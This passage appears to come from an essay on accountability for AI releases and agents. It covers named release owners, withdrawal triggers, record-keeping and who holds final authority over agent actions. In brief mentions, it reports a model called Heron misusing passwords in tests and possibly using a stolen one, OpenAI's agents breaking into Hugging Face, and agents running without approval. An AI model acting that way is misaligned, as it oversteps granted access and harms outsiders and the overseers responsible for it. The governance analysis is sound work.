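| Who withdraws it | Farah, head of operations, or the deputy on call, within an hour and without asking Lind. An observed drill on 20 April took 41 minutes. |
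| What happened | Blank until the review. |

Two failures in 300 tests is a rate of about 0.7%, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2%. If customers ran 10,000 similar jobs a day, the measured rate would lead to about 67 misused passwords a day. Lind's restriction is therefore essential to her case. Her reasoning is weaker for the other tools because she had little evidence about them. Castro's 3,000 extra tests, if all had passed, would have lowered the plausible maximum to about 0.1%.

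Suppose that on 20 May Heron uses a stolen password through its web browser, and Farah withdraws Heron. An investigator would see that Castro had warned of this behaviour and that Lind had knowingly accepted the risk. Lind could have changed the outcome on her own by refusing, so her degree of responsibility is 1. How much blame she deserves depends on whether the benefits of releasing in May justified skipping the extra tests. If Heron had instead helped someone make a biological weapon, the investigator would start with Brandt's evidence, and Lind might have a good defence.

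The trigger would be much less useful if Farah needed Lind's permission, because Lind has just defended the release in writing and would probably be slow to admit that it had failed.

### Objections to naming people

Bankers worried that the Senior Managers Regime would mean "heads on sticks", as Reuters' Huw Jones reported in 2020. A named owner without real power can become a moral crumple zone. Abarca was one of several executives who ran TSB's project, and the board oversaw it. The PRA replies that individual and collective responsibility complement each other, and TSB's fine was almost 600 times Abarca's. But shareholders bear most of a company's fine, so it doesn't show that the others involved answered for their part. A record of who supplied the evidence and who objected gives the owner some protection, because it can show that somebody misled her.

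People may also refuse good proposals to protect themselves. Some interviewees in Hickman and Brener's *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024) described a "cover your back" mentality. Suppose a release would bring customers £100 million in benefits, with a 1% chance of £2 billion in harm. The expected harm is £20 million, so the release is worthwhile. The owner would gain a £20,000 bonus by approving it, but would lose a career worth £5 million if the harm occurred. Her expected loss of £50,000 is larger than the bonus, so she refuses.

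Rosenbacke and colleagues propose reducing this problem by having reviewers judge the decision on the evidence available at the time, whatever the outcome. If such a review would clear the owner four times out of five, her expected loss falls to £10,000 and she approves the release. This works only if she trusts the reviewers, and after a disaster the public may not accept their verdict. Companies should also record their reasons for long delays, because otherwise only the people who say "go" risk embarrassment.

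Keeping records takes time, which could delay beneficial releases. The British reforms suggest that the burden depends heavily on how many people and decisions the rules cover, since much of what ministers want to cut comes from annual checks on large numbers of less senior staff. This is a problem for Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want records of earlier decisions as well as the release. A sensible compromise would be to keep full records for releases, large training runs and internal deployments, and a line or two for other decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues also predict that well-documented developers will sell more because customers can defend buying from them, but they offer no data for this and concede that it depends on buyers asking for the records.

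The hardest objection to answer is that people will write the records with lawsuits in mind. *Musk v. Altman* showed AI companies that a court may examine their internal decisions, which gives them a reason to leave doubts out. Hickman and Brener's interviewees described a similar effect in finance, where the references that firms must exchange about senior recruits can become vague because firms fear being sued. Keeping the full record with a supervisor might help, though a court could probably still demand it. Requiring numbers helps more, because a statement like "2 of 300 tests failed and the limit was zero" is hard to soften without lying, unlike "the remaining risk is acceptable," which can mean almost anything.

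### Who has the final say over an AI agent

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) argues that a business deploying an AI agent should have final authority over its high-impact actions, because the business authorises them, knows the setting and bears the consequences. A developer may understand the model better but can't know whether a bank's customer has disputed a payment or what a hospital promised a patient. Wang also compared official guidance from the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and found more support for shared responsibility than for control by the developer.

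Wang accepts that developers need strong authority over whether a frontier model is safe to release, so the disagreement is about particular actions once a business is using the model. Wang has an interest in the conclusion because the paper also recommends a scheme from Wang's earlier work, in which each action carries a certificate showing who approved it and on what evidence.

The argument from consequences is good when the business would suffer, as when an agent orders the wrong parts. It is much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

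A business may also take too few actions to notice a rare fault. Suppose one action in 100,000 goes badly wrong. A business whose agent takes 1,000 actions a month would see a failure about once in eight years, while a developer serving 10,000 such businesses could see 100 a month. The business should decide whether an action goes ahead, but a developer that detects a fault the business cannot see should also be able to stop the action. A hospital would need a fallback if the developer stopped its agent, because a sudden halt could hurt patients.

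Giving a person final authority over every action is also impractical at scale. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person spends two minutes checking each one, the checks take about 333 hours a day, so the business will mostly approve limits in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore require a register that gives each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate system would log what the agent did. In one survey they cite, commissioned by a vendor of control tools, 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved.

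In Britain, the FCA's Mills Review, published in July 2026, found that the Senior Managers Regime still works well where AI assists people, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). Simmons & Simmons report that the review found the regime under more strain where an AI system acts within limits and people only monitor it. A senior manager would still be responsible for the system, but would find it harder to show that she had taken reasonable steps to control it. The review recommends that the FCA clarify what those steps are.
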